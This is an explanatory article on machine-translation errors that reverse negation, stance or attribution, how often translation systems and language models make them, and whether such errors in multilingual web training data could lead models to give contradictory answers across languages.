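# Translation errors that reverse meaning in multilingual training data, and what language models learn from them

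## What is a meaning-reversing translation error, and how could it affect a language model?

A meaning-reversing translation error is a mistake that gives a translated sentence the opposite meaning of the original. For example, the warning "Honey is not safe for babies under one year old" on an English health page might become a statement that honey is safe for them in the Turkish version. The translation can be fluent, so a reader without the original has little reason to suspect an error. Linguists use the term polarity for whether a sentence affirms or denies something. The term can be stretched slightly to cover whether a text speaks for or against something. An error that reverses polarity in either sense is a polarity flip.

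These errors could affect large language models, the systems behind chatbots, because the models learn from huge collections of web text in many languages, and translation software produced some of that text. A model trained on the honey warning in English and its reverse in Turkish could, in principle, give parents different advice depending on the language they ask in.

### How languages express negation

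In logic, negation is an operator, written ¬, that turns a true proposition into a false one and vice versa. Miestamo (2017), in *Negation*, a handbook survey of the world's languages, treats this change of truth value as the core of negation in ordinary speech too. Linguists have never reported a language without grammatical means of expressing negation.

Ordinary sentences express negation in more varied ways than the notation *p* and ¬*p* does. The negation cue is the part of a sentence that expresses the negation. In English it can be a single word such as "not", a longer expression such as "no more", or a prefix such as the "im-" of "imprecise". The most common cue is "not", with 57% of occurrences, followed by "no" with 21%, according to *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

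The scope of a negation cue is the part of the sentence whose truth value the cue reverses, and it can extend well beyond the neighbouring word. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) gives the example "Mary came to the lecture with no books". The cue stands next to "books", but its scope is the whole sentence, just as in "Mary did not come to the lecture with books". One part of the scope is usually denied most directly, and linguists call that part the focus. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) gives the example "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008". The focus is "until 2008", so most readers conclude that the files were released in 2008. If a translator drops the "n't", readers will think that releases continued until 2008 and then stopped, which is wrong about the periods both before and after that date.

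In *It's not a Non-Issue*, a study of how translation systems handle negation, Hossain, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) distinguish clausal negation, which denies a whole clause ("Skies are not blue"), from constituent negation, which denies a smaller part of one. Lexical negation sits inside a word, either marked by an affix, as in "unhappy", or unmarked, as in the verb "lack". The effect of losing a negative affix depends on the word. "Married" and "unmarried" are contradictory, in Miestamo's terms, since everyone is one or the other. "Happy" and "unhappy" are only contrary, because a person can be neither, so a translator who drops the "un-" replaces one state with its opposite and skips the neutral states between them.

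Languages mark clausal negation in very different ways. For the World Atlas of Language Structures, Dryer, in *Negative Morphemes*, classified 1,157 languages. In 502 of them the marker is a separate, uninflected word like English "not", and in 395 it is an affix on the verb. Another 119 require two markers at once. Standard French has two as well: "Je ne vois pas la lune" ("I do not see the moon") puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it. In casual French, however, speakers often leave out "ne", and "pas", which originally meant "step", does the work alone. (Dryer files French under single particles for this reason.)

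Finnish belongs to a much smaller group of 47 languages with a negative auxiliary verb. "The dogs are barking outside" is "Koirat haukkuvat ulkona", and "The dogs are not barking outside" is "Koirat eivät hauku ulkona". The negative verb "ei" takes the ending for "they" and becomes "eivät", while the verb for barking loses that ending. Turkish negation is harder to spot. In "unut-ma-dı-m" ("I have not forgotten"), it is the syllable "ma" between the stem and the endings for tense and person. Hossain and colleagues manually checked translations into English from five languages and found the most negation errors in those from Turkish and the fewest in those from Finnish. They suggest that the conspicuous Finnish verb is easier for a system to recognise.

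Translating each negation cue literally can reverse a sentence's meaning. The Romanian for "Nobody came", "Nimeni n-a venit", contains both "nobody" and "not", so a word-for-word English version would mean that everybody came. Short answers to negative questions can cause the same error. In English, answering "no" to "Didn't the dog bark?" means that it didn't bark, but Miestamo notes that the corresponding Japanese answer means that it did.

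A good translation of a negated sentence may contain no negation word. Hossain and colleagues give a Spanish sentence that can be translated literally as "The thief was not worried until the police arrived" or equally well as "The thief only worried when the police arrived". Comparing the number of negation words in the source and the translation is therefore a poor test for polarity flips.

### Which errors reverse a sentence

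Hossain and colleagues sort negation errors into four types. Their examples come from systems entered in the 2018 and 2019 editions of WMT, an annual translation competition, and they compare each system's output with a human translation, called the reference. The judgement in the table's last column applies only to the example shown, because the same type of error can do more or less damage elsewhere.

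| Type of error | Reference | System output | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: the output lacks the negation cue (Turkish to English) | "Don't run for public office, if you can't take heat from voters." | "if you can't take criticism from voters, you're a candidate for state duty" | Yes |
| Reversal: the output means the opposite (Lithuanian to English) | "asks for reversal of the verdict of not guilty" | "asks for the conviction to be lifted" | Yes |
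| Wrong scope: the negation applies to the wrong part (Finnish to English) | "The reason is not the Last Judgment" | "The last judgment is not the reason" | No |
| Mistranslated negated element: the system gets the thing denied wrong (German to English) | "No exchange of personal data occurred" | "There was no exchange of personnel" | No |

The Turkish case is a clear polarity flip. The source ends in "olma" ("don't be"), and the system dropped the negative suffix "-ma", so a warning against standing for office became a statement that the thin-skinned reader is already a candidate. The Lithuanian case is subtler and arguably worse. In the source, a lawyer for the family of a dead motorcyclist wants the court to overturn an acquittal. In the translation, the lawyer wants to overturn a conviction. This reverses both the outcome of the trial and the family's position, although no single "not"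 is obviously missing. The two types overlap because one describes the error in the sentence and the other describes its effect on the meaning.

The scope example is weak. The Finnish source, "Viimeinen tuomio ei ole syy", has the same word order as the system's output, and both English versions deny that the Last Judgment is the reason. At most the emphasis differs. Scope errors can do far more harm. For example, if a law permits shops not to open on Sundays, a translation that says the law does not permit shops to open on Sundays keeps every word but turns a freedom into a ban. The German error differs from both of these because its output is false but is still a denial, like the source.

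Omission and reversal are therefore the most worrying types of error, though scope errors occasionally reverse meaning too. In *Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation*, Tang, Rönchen and colleagues (2021) checked translations between English and German and between English and Chinese by hand. In three of the four directions, the main error was under-translation, in which the system left the negation cue untranslated. Older statistical systems had more often put the negation in the wrong place. The typical mistake of newer systems is thus the one most likely to reverse a sentence's meaning. However, they translated more than nine in ten negations correctly, and Hossain and colleagues also describe outright contradictions as rare.

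A translator can also reverse a text's stance, the position it expresses for or against something, while keeping every negation word. In an invented example, a reviewer writes, "I cannot recommend this clinic highly enough." If the translation amounts to "I cannot really recommend this clinic", it keeps the "not" but turns praise into a complaint.

An attribution error assigns a statement, opinion or action to the wrong person or group. For example, "The minister accused the union of lying about the accident" might become "The union accused the minister of lying about the accident". The translation preserves the polarity but swaps the accuser and the accused, so anyone who learns from it learns something false about both.

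### How a multilingual model learns from web text

Developers build a language model in stages, and pretraining is the first and largest. They feed the model long stretches of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next more probable. This adjustment doesn't depend directly on whether the text is true, so training on a sentence whose meaning was reversed in translation makes its wording more probable, just as training on a correct sentence does.

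The training text comes mostly from the web. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) built FineWeb2, a large public collection, from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. They extracted the text, identified each page's main language, removed near-duplicates within each language, and discarded pages that failed simple tests of form, such as a limit on repeated words. About five billion documents in over a thousand languages remained. No step checked translated pages against their originals.

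The model also usually can't compare a translation with its original, because the two are normally unconnected in a pretraining collection. Researchers call sentences or documents in different languages that are translations of each other parallel text, or multi-way parallel text when the same content exists in three or more languages. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined a sample of English, German, Spanish and French web text. Documents in two languages made up about 2% of the sample. Only 14% of those, or roughly 0.3% of the whole sample, were parallel, such as a flat listing with French and English descriptions on one page.

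Some developers make new translations instead of using those already on the web. Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026), in *MultiSynt/MT*, translated a large sample of English web pages into 36 languages for use as pretraining data. Such text may carry translationese, the statistical traits that distinguish translated text from text first written in a language. Because the originals are known, a developer could also place each document beside its translation. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *How to Use Parallel Data for Multilingual Pretraining*. They describe the standard practice as drawing originals and translations independently during training. Under that practice, the flipped Turkish honey page will rarely appear together with the English warning.

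### What it means for a model to believe something

Here, a language model's belief means an answer it gives consistently across rewordings of a question. Using the word this way need not imply that the model has any inner experience. One tradition in philosophy already defines human belief through behaviour. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel holds that to believe there is beer in the fridge is to be disposed to act and react as someone with that belief would, by going to the fridge when you want a beer and being surprised if there is none. The nearest equivalent for a language model is its pattern of answers.

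Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it is useful to describe models as having beliefs. They asked models about several hundred cases, such as whether a certain patient has kidney disease. They presented each case in 16 different ways, some asking for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used some of the answers to infer a single number, the model's degree of belief, and used that number to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the answers correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, but much less often for weaker ones.

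A single odd answer in Turkish is poor evidence by comparison, because a model's answers can conflict even within English. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained models on documents written to support false claims, then tested whether the models applied those claims to related tasks and maintained them when challenged. One model, trained to accept a false law of gravity, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Convincing evidence would be consistent "yes" answers to many versions of the honey question in Turkish and consistent "no" answers in English.

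The prompting language is the language someone uses to ask the model a question. Cross-lingual consistency is the degree to which a model gives equivalent answers to the same question in different prompting languages.

### The suspected chain

No published study appears to have traced a reversed translation from a web page to what a model learned from it. The concern that these errors mislead models rests on five steps, each of which needs its own evidence.

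1. A translation system makes the error. It drops the "not" from the honey warning and produces a fluent Turkish sentence.
2. Someone publishes the result. A website owner who translates pages automatically, perhaps into languages that nobody on the staff reads, may never look at it. (A developer who translates training data directly skips this link.)
3. The filters keep it. Tests for language, duplication and form have no obvious reason to reject a well-formed sentence that happens to be false.
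4. The model learns it. This link looks doubtful for any single page, because the model may also read many Turkish pages with the correct warning. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents to implant each false claim. They were overriding what a finished model had already learned, so the figure is no minimum, but it is a long way from one stray mistranslation. An obscure subject with few Turkish pages, or the same error repeated across many sites, would be a more plausible case.
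5. The model expresses the error in one language but not in others. Asked in Turkish it calls honey safe, and asked in English it warns against it.

The fifth link works against the fourth. Models can use in one language what they learned from text in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. If transfer is strong, the many correct English pages may correct the Turkish answer, or an error common enough in one language may spread to the others. Either way, the model's answers end up agreeing across languages. A contradiction lasts only if the false version is common enough in Turkish for the model to learn it and transfer from English is too weak to correct it.

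## How often do translation systems reverse a negation?

No study appears to have counted how often translation systems reverse a negation. Researchers have instead counted the share of negations that systems get wrong, which is larger because many of the wrong translations are still negative. Systems built between about 2012 and 2020 got between 3% and 17% of negations wrong, depending largely on the language. Recent language models do better, and they almost never fail on short, simple sentences. The older figures still matter because pages translated by those systems can stay on the web for years and end up in training data.

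These percentages refer only to negations or to sentences that contain one, so the error rate across a whole text is lower. Hossain and colleagues found negation in 9.6% to 20% of the source sentences in the WMT test sets. It was more common in online reviews (23–29% of sentences), books (29%) and transcripts of conversation (27–30%). If a quarter of the sentences on a review site contain a negation and a system gets 8% of those wrong, about 2% of the site's sentences will have a negation error. Because the test sets contain less negation than ordinary text, competition scores give these errors too little weight.

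### Statistical systems

Until the mid-2010s, most translation software was statistical. It extracted matching phrases from millions of translated sentence pairs and assembled new translations from them. Fancellu and Webber (2015), in *Translating Negation*, checked one such system, the University of Edinburgh's entry in a 2012 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation. The 250 news sentences they examined contained 66 negation cues. The system translated 58 correctly, deleted four and put four in the wrong place.

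In all four deletions, the cue was part of a longer word or of a fixed combination with the word it negated. "Bùshǎo", for example, is literally "not few" and means "many". The system translated these expressions using stored rules whose English side contained no negation. In the news sentences, it never deleted a cue that stood on its own.

A misplaced negation could change the meaning as much as a missing one. In one source sentence, the speaker says of a man that he "never showed any bias against me". The system's version begins "he never mentioned to him" and ends "i have bias against china". The system kept the word "never" but applied it to a different verb, so the speaker now admits to a bias. A count of deleted negation cues would miss this reversal. Such shifts were common in the news sentences, where 21 of 98 subjects, objects and similar parts of the negated statements moved outside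 the scope of the negation.

### Neural systems and their quality scores

Neural systems, which replaced statistical ones in the late 2010s, generate a translation word by word from a numerical representation of the source. Their output is usually fluent even when it is wrong. Hossain and colleagues examined the neural systems in the 2018 and 2019 WMT competitions, covering 17 translation directions.

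Human judges in these competitions rate translations from 0 to 100. Because some judges are harsher than others, the organisers rescale each judge's ratings so that 0 is the judge's own average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. For each translation direction, Hossain and colleagues compared the best system's average score on negated sentences with its average on all sentences. The score for negated sentences was 69% lower from Turkish to English, 66% lower from English to Turkish and 60% lower from Lithuanian to English. But it was 46% higher from Finnish to English in 2018 and 21% higher from Kazakh to English in 2019.

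Hossain and colleagues manually checked translations in five languages, noting whether each contained a glaring error of meaning related to negation. The table shows these results beside the scores, which come from 2018 except for Lithuanian, a 2019 entry. A score that is 69% lower does not mean that the system got 69% of negations wrong.

| Direction | Score, all sentences | Score, negated sentences | Change | Negated sentences with a negation error |
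|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish to English | 0.045 | 0.014 | −69% | 17.2% |
| Lithuanian to English | 0.234 | 0.093 | −60% | 11.0% |
| Russian to English | 0.215 | 0.132 | −39% | 8.3% |
| German to English | 0.413 | 0.376 | −9% | 7.5% |
| Finnish to English | 0.153 | 0.223 | +46% | 2.7% |

The languages rank in the same order on both measures, but the drop in score isn't proportional to the share of errors. Russian and German had almost the same share of errors, but the Russian score fell by 39% and the German score by only 9%. The percentage change also depends heavily on the starting score. Turkish to English started so close to zero that a fall of 0.031 is a 69% drop. English to Turkish fell by a similar percentage, but by 0.183 points, about six times as much. In points, Turkish to English fell the least of the four directions that fell, despite having the most negation errors.

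The judges also rated whole sentences, so a wrong name or a clumsy clause lowers the score just as a lost "not" does. Negated sentences tend to be slightly longer, which could have made them harder to translate, but Hossain and colleagues got similar results in nearly every translation direction when they used only sentences of roughly average length. Although the Finnish score was higher, the system still made negation errors in 2.7% of the negated sentences.

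The hand-checked figures are closer to a flip rate, but they probably overstate it because they include every serious negation error, and few of these were outright contradictions. They could also miss some flips. Hossain and colleagues selected sentences with a negation in the English reference, so their check would have missed any "not" that a system inserted into a positive sentence.

Even within one language, some forms of negation were much less likely to cause errors than others. Of 46 German sentences with "kein" ("no" or "not a"), only one led to a negation error. Most of the German errors involved "nicht" ("not") modifying a verb. Figurative expressions also caused errors in several languages.

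A website owner could not have avoided these errors just by choosing the best system overall. In the 2019 Russian-to-English competition, one system ranked sixth out of 13 on all sentences but last on the negated ones. Automatic measures of quality were little help, because in most translation directions their scores matched human judgments less closely when a sentence contained negation. BLEU, the most widely used measure, counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, so a translation that loses only the "not" still shares nearly all of them.

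### The missing "not"

Tang and colleagues trained the neural systems they tested, which let them examine the errors more closely. They began with contrastive scoring. A neural system assigns a probability, P(T|S), to any translation T of a source sentence S. The researchers checked whether the system assigned a higher probability to a correct human translation or to a copy with its polarity reversed. For "The dog is not barking", the German candidates would be "Der Hund bellt nicht" and "Der Hund bellt".

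The best systems used the transformer, the network design that also underlies today's language models. From English to German, on a test set of nearly 27,000 such pairs, they gave the correct version the higher probability in 93.2% to 99.8% of cases, depending on how the researchers had reversed the meaning. From English to Chinese, the figure was 99.0% when the false version had an extra negation, but only 92.1% when it was missing one.

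Tang and colleagues conclude that the systems have a bias against negation. Sentence length might explain part of the gap. A sentence's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a version with one fewer word has an advantage unless the scoring corrects for length. But older statistical systems also deleted negations more often than they inserted them.

The researchers also checked the systems' own translations, because contrastive scoring doesn't show what a system would write by itself. They used 250 negated sentences in each direction between English and German, and passages from four Sherlock Holmes stories for English and Chinese. A translation counted as accurate if it conveyed the negation correctly, with or without a negation cue.

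| Direction | Negations translated accurately |
|---|---|
| English to German | 95.7% |
| German to English | 94.8% |
| English to Chinese | 93.4% |
| Chinese to English | 91.7% |

Tang and colleagues cite an earlier test that found only two errors in 130 negated sentences translated from English into Czech, German and Polish. They suggest their own figures are worse because they used more sentences and also checked the words being negated.

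Under-translation never occurred from German to English, where most mistakes involved the words being negated, but it was the main error in the other three directions. One Chinese sentence, about a character called Murillo, opens with "bu xing" ("not fortunate"). The human translator wrote "Unhappily, Murillo heard of", but the system translated "xing", left out "bu", and wrote "fortunately, Murillo knew that". As in the statistical system, the missing negation was part of a fixed expression.

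Chinese idioms caused several of these omissions. Tang and colleagues tried splitting the idioms into separate characters before translation, which restored some negations. But the system still dropped the second "not" in "bu gao bu ai" ("not tall, not short"), so the translation described a person of medium height as short.

A system could also reverse a sentence's meaning while keeping its negation. Given "spare no expense", one system produced Chinese that meant "not spend money to buy". It had translated "spare" as "spend", so an instruction to spend freely became an instruction to spend nothing.

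### Why a system drops a negation

A neural translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into numbers, and a decoder, which uses those numbers to write the translation. Information about a "not" in the source could get lost between the two. Tang and colleagues checked for this in their English–Chinese systems by measuring attention, the weight the decoder gives each source word as it produces the next word of the translation.

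The attention weights hardly distinguished the dropped cues from the others. Correctly translated cues had weights from 0.01 to 0.68, and most of the dropped cues fell in the same range. A measure that traces information through all the layers of the network also showed almost no relationship with whether a cue was dropped. The information seems to have reached the decoder, which still produced a positive sentence. A developer therefore can't find missing negations just by looking for source words that received little attention.

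The training data may be a better explanation. Tang and colleagues searched 24.7 million Chinese–English sentence pairs for a short list of negation words and characters. In 17.4% of the pairs, they found these in only one language, nearly always Chinese.

Many of the pairs in this 17.4% are not reversed translations but legitimate rephrasings, such as "different" for the Chinese "bu tong" ("not the same"). The search also missed English words with negative prefixes, such as "unknown", and counted "nan fei", the Chinese name for South Africa, as a negation because "fei" is also a negation character. When the researchers checked 100 pairs by hand, the search had misclassified 30. Some of the remaining pairs may contain real reversals, but nobody counted them.

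Tang and colleagues suspect that even the legitimate pairs cause errors. Many Chinese negations in these pairs have no visible counterpart in English, so a system trained on them may learn to leave out the "not". This is harmless if the system also chooses a word such as "different", but writing "the same" reverses the meaning. The researchers suggest removing mismatched pairs from the training data, but they did not train a system without them, so their explanation remains a hypothesis.

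### Language models as translators

General-purpose language models can now translate on request. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (October 2026), Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues tested six open models, mainly in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

One of their test sets has 216 sentences adapted from FLORES, a standard collection of translated text, each in a positive and a negative version. Another language model judged the translations, and by its ratings all six models preserved polarity in at least 97% of translations from English and at least 93% of translations into English. The failures include missing clauses and ambiguous translations, so the share of translations that reverse a negation must be lower than the failure rate.

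In a second set, made up of short artificial sentences such as "She is not at the store", translation almost always preserved whether a sentence was negated, except for negated Chinese sentences. For those, an automatic search for negation words marked 49 of 600 translations as failures during development. The researchers read these 49 and found that 44 expressed the negation in another way, for instance with "unclear" instead of "not clear". At most five of the 600, or less than 1%, were real failures.

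This figure is not directly comparable with the 8% of negations that the earlier Chinese-to-English system got wrong. The models have probably improved a great deal, but the test was also much easier. The earlier system was translating detective stories full of idioms, while Nguyen and colleagues tested only plain verbal negation, excluding words such as "never" and "nothing" and sentences in which the negation was ambiguous. Even their adapted FLORES sentences had at most 30 words in the original English.

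The languages that Nguyen and colleagues tested were also convenient. In all of them, including four added later, the negation they used was a separate word or, in French, a pair of words. They tested no language like Turkish, which marks negation inside the verb.

### An internal direction for negation

The main aim of Nguyen and colleagues was to find out how the models represent negation internally. At each layer of its network, a language model represents each token as a long list of numbers. The researchers took pairs of sentences such as "We will not finish the chapter tonight" and "We will finish the chapter tonight", and recorded the numbers for "finish" in both. They subtracted the positive version from the negative one and averaged the differences:

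*d* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ,neg − *h*ᵢ,pos)

Here *h*ᵢ,neg and *h*ᵢ,pos are the lists of numbers for the negative and positive sentences in pair *i*, and there are *N* = 150 pairs. Averaging largely cancels out what is specific to any one topic, such as chapters. The result, *d*, is a direction in the model's internal space that points from affirmation to negation.

The researchers then asked the model to translate new sentences and changed its internal numbers at one layer while it did so:

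*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

A positive α adds negation and a negative α removes it. A translation counted as a success if it had the opposite polarity, was in the right language, avoided degenerate repetition and kept the rest of the content. The table shows the percentage of successes by source language, with added negations first and removed negations second.

| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
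|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 74 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

These success rates show that the direction controls polarity, but they come from deliberate tampering and don't measure how often the models reverse a sentence on their own. The direction also affects negation expressed without the word "not". Removing negation worked for 30 of the 44 Chinese sentences that the models had translated with an antonym or a negative prefix, for example turning "We are unwilling to participate" into "We want to participate".

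A direction calculated from English sentences alone also worked in the other languages. Across the six models, it added a negation in 48% to 100% of cases and removed one in 77% to 99%. Nguyen and colleagues then tested the English direction in three of the models on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian. They had not used these languages to choose their settings, and the direction worked at least 85% of the time. The models therefore seem to represent negation in a largely shared form, even though the languages express it with different words in different parts of the sentence.

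In the three models they examined further, the researchers could reverse the meaning of most sentences by adjusting a single feature. They found the feature with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In Gemma 3 4B, one feature responds mainly to negation markers, including English "not", French "pas" and Vietnamese "không". Changing only that feature added or removed negations in at least 91% of cases in each of the four main languages.

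As a control, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the negation direction with random numbers of the same overall size. The random changes never added a negation, but they removed one in up to 8% of cases, depending on the model and language. This fits the earlier finding that translation systems lose negations more easily than they add them. If accidental errors follow the same pattern, machine-translated text will contain more sentences that have lost a negation, like the honey warning in the previous section, than sentences that have gained one.

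### Commercial systems, rare languages and long texts

Most people don't use small open models to translate websites, and website text is rarely as tidy as a test sentence. The most demanding recent test of commercial models, *From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026), used Pali, the ancient language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. In May 2026, the researchers had Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate 1,700 passages into English. Half the passages had at least 34 Pali words. The researchers gave the models no surrounding context and turned extended reasoning off or down to a minimum, so the models may do better in normal use.

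The researchers compared each model translation with three published human translations of the same passage. Using a numerical representation of meaning, they measured the model translation's distance from the average of the human ones, then divided it by the human translations' typical distance from that average. Of the 6,800 model translations, 1,203 had a ratio above 1.5, and a panel of three other language models judged whether these contained errors.

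The panel found five main kinds of major error, including negation and polarity errors. Major errors of all kinds affected 7.9% of the translations that scored between 1.5 and 2, and 51.6% of those above 3. These figures don't give a rate for reversed negations, because the panel judged only the most unusual translations. The test may also be especially likely to miss a dropped "not", because a translation with only one word changed could stay close to the human versions and never reach the panel. Metzger and colleagues acknowledge that a low score doesn't guarantee an accurate translation, although major errors were less common among the low-scoring translations they checked.

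Tests of commercial systems on major languages often leave negation out. In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of English-Russian MT in 2025*, Manakhimova, Kulinovskaya and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading systems, including Gemini, Claude 4 and GPT-4.1, on 465 difficult items. The systems passed between 84% and 93% of them. The items fall into 13 categories, from false friends to verb tenses, and negation isn't one of them. Negation does appear incidentally, as in the item "it was not war that completely ravaged East Asian states in 1997". The researchers print a good and a bad Russian translation of this item. Both keep the "not", and the bad one fails only because its word order is unnatural.

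Most of those items are single sentences, and no test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted reversed negations across whole documents. If a system gets just 1% of negations wrong and the errors are independent, a page with 30 negations has a 26% chance of containing at least one mistake. The true figure could be lower, since a model given the whole page may use the context to avoid errors.

Double negation is another gap. *The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) is a plan for testing translation systems on Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two languages of Namibia. It includes a category for negation, with examples such as "I never said I wouldn't go". If a system drops "never", this becomes "I said I wouldn't go", and if it drops the "n't", it becomes "I never said I would go". The plan cites Hossain and colleagues for the claim that negation has historically been the most common failure in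 machine translation. Their study doesn't support so strong a claim, because it didn't compare negation errors with other kinds of error.

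## How often does translation change who said something, or whether they approved?

Translation software can turn praise into a complaint, or attribute an action to the wrong person, even when it keeps every "not". No study appears to have measured how often either happens in ordinary text. Some published figures are as high as 65%, but they cover words or posts that researchers chose because they cause translation problems. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that newer systems still distort opinions, but don't show how often.

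### Praise that becomes a complaint

An Egyptian reader who loved a novel may call it "rahiba", which means "terrible" in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, but often means "great" in everyday dialect. Linguists call words with two opposite senses contronyms. Saadany and Orăsan (2020), in *Is it Great or Terrible?*, ran about 230,000 sentences from Arabic book reviews through Google Translate. One reviewer had called a novel great apart from its ending, but the English version was "The narration is terrible, its only flaw is the last part". Another enthusiastic review became "The novel is horrible, I advise everyone to read it".

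By rough estimates, 65% of the positive uses of such words were translated as negative, and positive uses made up 40% of the total, so about a quarter of all uses were reversed. In a separate test on held-out reviews, the system correctly translated only 6% of the positive uses. It nearly always chose the formal sense, which mostly affected enthusiastic reviews but could also affect harsh ones. For example, a reader's comment that an author's work was "not that great" was translated as "not terrible".

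Saadany and Orăsan read 1,000 suspicious sentences and found four other causes of error:

- **Dialect words.** A "silly" story became a "sweet" one.
- **Idioms.** The Arabic for "his blood is light" means that someone is funny. The system translated it literally, which usually produced nonsense rather than the opposite opinion.
- **Missing vowel marks.** Arabic writers usually leave these out, and without them "tiring" looks the same as "tired".
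- **Negation.** Egyptian dialect can attach it to the verb, and "I didn't like it" became "I love it".

To find suspicious sentences, the researchers ran a sentiment classifier, a program that labels text as positive or negative, on about 13,000 of the translations. In some 6,000 cases, nearly half, the label didn't match the reviewer's star rating. Such a mismatch can occur even when the translation is correct. The researchers had cut the reviews into pieces of at most 20 words, so a piece of a five-star review can be a complaint about the last chapter. The classifier also makes mistakes.

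The figures for tweets have the same problem. In *Analysing Mistranslation of Emotions in Multilingual Tweets by Online MT Tools*, Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to pick out translations that seemed to express the wrong emotion. Native speakers then checked samples of these and found that the emotion was wrong in about 8% of the Spanish-to-English sample, 27% of the English-to-Spanish, 41% of the English-to-Arabic and 61% of the English-to-Romanian. The rates for all tweets must be lower, unless the classifier missed a great many errors.

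Most of these errors did not involve negation. In translations from English to Spanish, hashtags caused 44% of them, and grammar, including negation, caused less than 13%. For example, "#disappointed" became the Spanish for "designed". Some of the negation errors even kept the negative word, as when "A trip to the dentist never gets easier" became the Portuguese for "A trip to the dentist has never been easier".

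### Why some tests find no problem

Other researchers have concluded that translation preserves opinions well. In *Machine Translation for Accessible Multi-Language Text Analysis* (2023), the median accuracy of sentiment classification on tweets rose from 65% in the original languages to 70% after Google translated the tweets into English. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (2026) tested a language model's translations of English posts into Polish. Classifiers trained to recognise moral themes, such as care and fairness, did almost equally well in both languages.

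These results are more reassuring about classifiers than about the translations. Machine translation tends to replace rare words with common ones, which makes text easier to classify. Osorio, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil is in the Details*, found that this simplification artificially raised a classifier's scores on United Nations documents. A classifier trained on translated reviews can also adapt to a consistent error. If "great" regularly becomes "terrible" in five-star reviews, the classifier can learn to treat "terrible" as praise. But a language model trained on the same reviews is also trained on a great deal of ordinary English, where "terrible" is a criticism.

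Averages can also hide reversals, because average sentiment stays the same if a system turns as many complaints into praise as praise into complaints. In *Measuring Sentiment Bias in Machine Translation*, Hartung, Herygers and colleagues (2023) compared three open translation models on five languages and found no consistent shift in sentiment, but this doesn't rule out such reversals.

The most direct recent test of stance has a similar limitation. Shafiabadi and Yvon (2026), in *Biases in Translation*, adapted two standard statistical tests to check whether translation shifts opinions. One of them, McNemar's test, uses only the texts whose stance changed. In its usual form, *b* is the number that went from support to opposition, *c* is the number that went the other way, and the test statistic is

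χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If 20 texts turn hostile and five turn friendly, the result is 9, which would be very unlikely if the two kinds of error were equally common. If 20 go each way, the result is 0, although the system has reversed 40 texts. The test therefore detects an imbalance between the two kinds of error, not the total number of errors. Shafiabadi and Yvon applied their method to twelve multilingual models, and none reliably preserved stance in every language direction.

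Kabir, Ahmed and colleagues found in *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* that modern language models also change how a text would be labelled, for instance for sentiment, so switching to one doesn't solve the problem. Instructions may not help much. In *Beyond Semantics* (2026), two of the small models tested preserved emotion better without instructions to pay attention to it.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* reports its lowest translation scores mostly for collections with a lot of African American English, which is consistent with the trouble with Arabic dialect. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (2025) compared translations of European Parliament speeches across 420 language pairs and found that mainstream parties were translated better than outsider parties. A worse translation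 may only be clumsier, so this doesn't show that outsider parties' positions were reversed more often.

### A score that notices sentiment

Reversing an opinion in translation, like losing a "not", barely lowers the translation's automatic quality score. Saadany, Orăsan and colleagues (2021), in *Sentiment-Aware Measure (SAM) for Evaluating Sentiment Transfer by Machine Translation Systems*, collected 300 translated tweets whose only error was in the sentiment and 100 whose sentiment was correct. People rated how well each translation conveyed the feeling of the original. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the word-matching score BLEU's agreement with these ratings was 0.16, and the best of the three automatic scores tested reached only 0.39.

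In one tweet, an Arabic speaker exclaimed at how much happiness there was, but the translation changed "happiness" to "anger". BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, gave this translation 0.85 out of 1. Opposites such as "happiness" and "anger" appear in similar sentences, so their representations are similar.

Saadany and colleagues' correction looks only at the words that differ between the translation and a human reference. A dictionary gives each word a sentiment value *s* between −1 and 1. The value for each side is a weighted average in which strongly emotional words count for more:

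*S* = Σ *s*ᵢ|*s*ᵢ| / Σ |*s*ᵢ|

The original quality score, *C*, then falls in proportion to the gap between the reference and the translation:

corrected score = *C* × (1 − |*S*ref − *S*trans| / 2)

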